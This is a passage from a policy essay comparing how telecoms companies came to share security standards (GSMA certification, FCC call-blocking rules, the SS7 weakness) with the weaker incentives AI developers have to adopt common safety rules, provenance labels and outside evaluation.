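The scheme also can't settle whether a government should trust a supplier. Huawei put equipment through the GSMA's tests, but Britain still ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers worried about the Chinese government and the effect of American sanctions on Huawei's supplies.

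The industry softened the British rules on timing. After a consultation in 2022, the government gave the largest providers an extra year, until March 2024, to take the first measures, but it kept the duties themselves. Operators and associations had both replied to the consultation, so the change doesn't show which of them had more influence.

The GSMA promoted its scheme as a way to spare manufacturers from a different test in every country. Governments can use such a scheme in place of a law or as part of one. Germany's cybersecurity agency based a national certification on it in 2022. The FCC, by contrast, cited 3GPP's security specifications among the existing standards that the January 2025 ruling had failed to consider. It used the industry's voluntary work as an argument against a legal duty, whether or not the engineers at 3GPP wanted that.

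### Why connected networks agree, and why AI developers might not

A phone network that can't reach other networks is almost worthless to its customers. Each company is therefore better off adopting a common standard than staying outside it, even if it would have preferred a different one. Chemical companies had no such reason to join Responsible Care, because a plant runs just as well without other companies' cooperation.

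Smaller companies have more to lose from a broken connection than large ones, so they may also want a regulator to guarantee connections. In October 2025 four associations met the FCC to discuss the move to fully internet-based phone networks. According to CCA (2025), which represents smaller mobile carriers, they asked the FCC to protect existing connections and stressed the "ongoing need for FCC involvement". A month later one of the four, NCTA, welcomed the end of the Salt Typhoon duties in USTelecom's *Joint Statement on FCC Rescinding Declaratory Ruling on CALEA* (2025). NCTA wanted the FCC to oversee its members' access to other companies' networks, but not the security of their own.

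Phone companies' need to connect with each other makes their networks compatible more reliably than it makes them safe. For decades they used a signalling system called SS7, whose designers assumed that every network was trustworthy. In 2017 criminals used it to redirect German bank customers' text messages and empty their accounts. The weakness had been public for years, and the GSMA had advised operators on how to filter suspicious messages, but operators could still connect calls and texts without the filters.

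AI developers need one another much less than telecoms companies do. Someone can use Claude without OpenAI's cooperation, and a developer can skip a test for biological weapons risks without losing a connection to anyone. The telecoms record therefore gives little reason to expect common rules on dangerous capabilities to emerge simply because they would be useful.

AI products do have to connect in some places. AI agents use other companies' software, and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol became a common way to connect the two after its release in 2024. Protocols like this could also carry safety information, such as an agent's identity and who authorised it.

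Labels for AI-generated images resemble signed phone calls even more closely. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to C2PA, a group that writes a standard for attaching signed records of origin to files. The record helps only if websites preserve it and show it to users, and many remove it on upload. The developer pays to add the signature, but its usefulness depends on other companies, as with signed calls.

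Telecoms regulators also have an unusually strong penalty because phone companies need to connect to each other. Phone companies must file their plans for preventing illegal calls in an FCC database, and other companies must refuse calls directly from any that aren't listed. In August 2025 the FCC removed more than 1,200 companies from the database. Those companies could not ignore the rule, because their competitors had to enforce it. A government could try something similar in AI by telling cloud companies not to supply computing power to a developer that refuses outside evaluation, but a developer with its own data centres could carry on without them.
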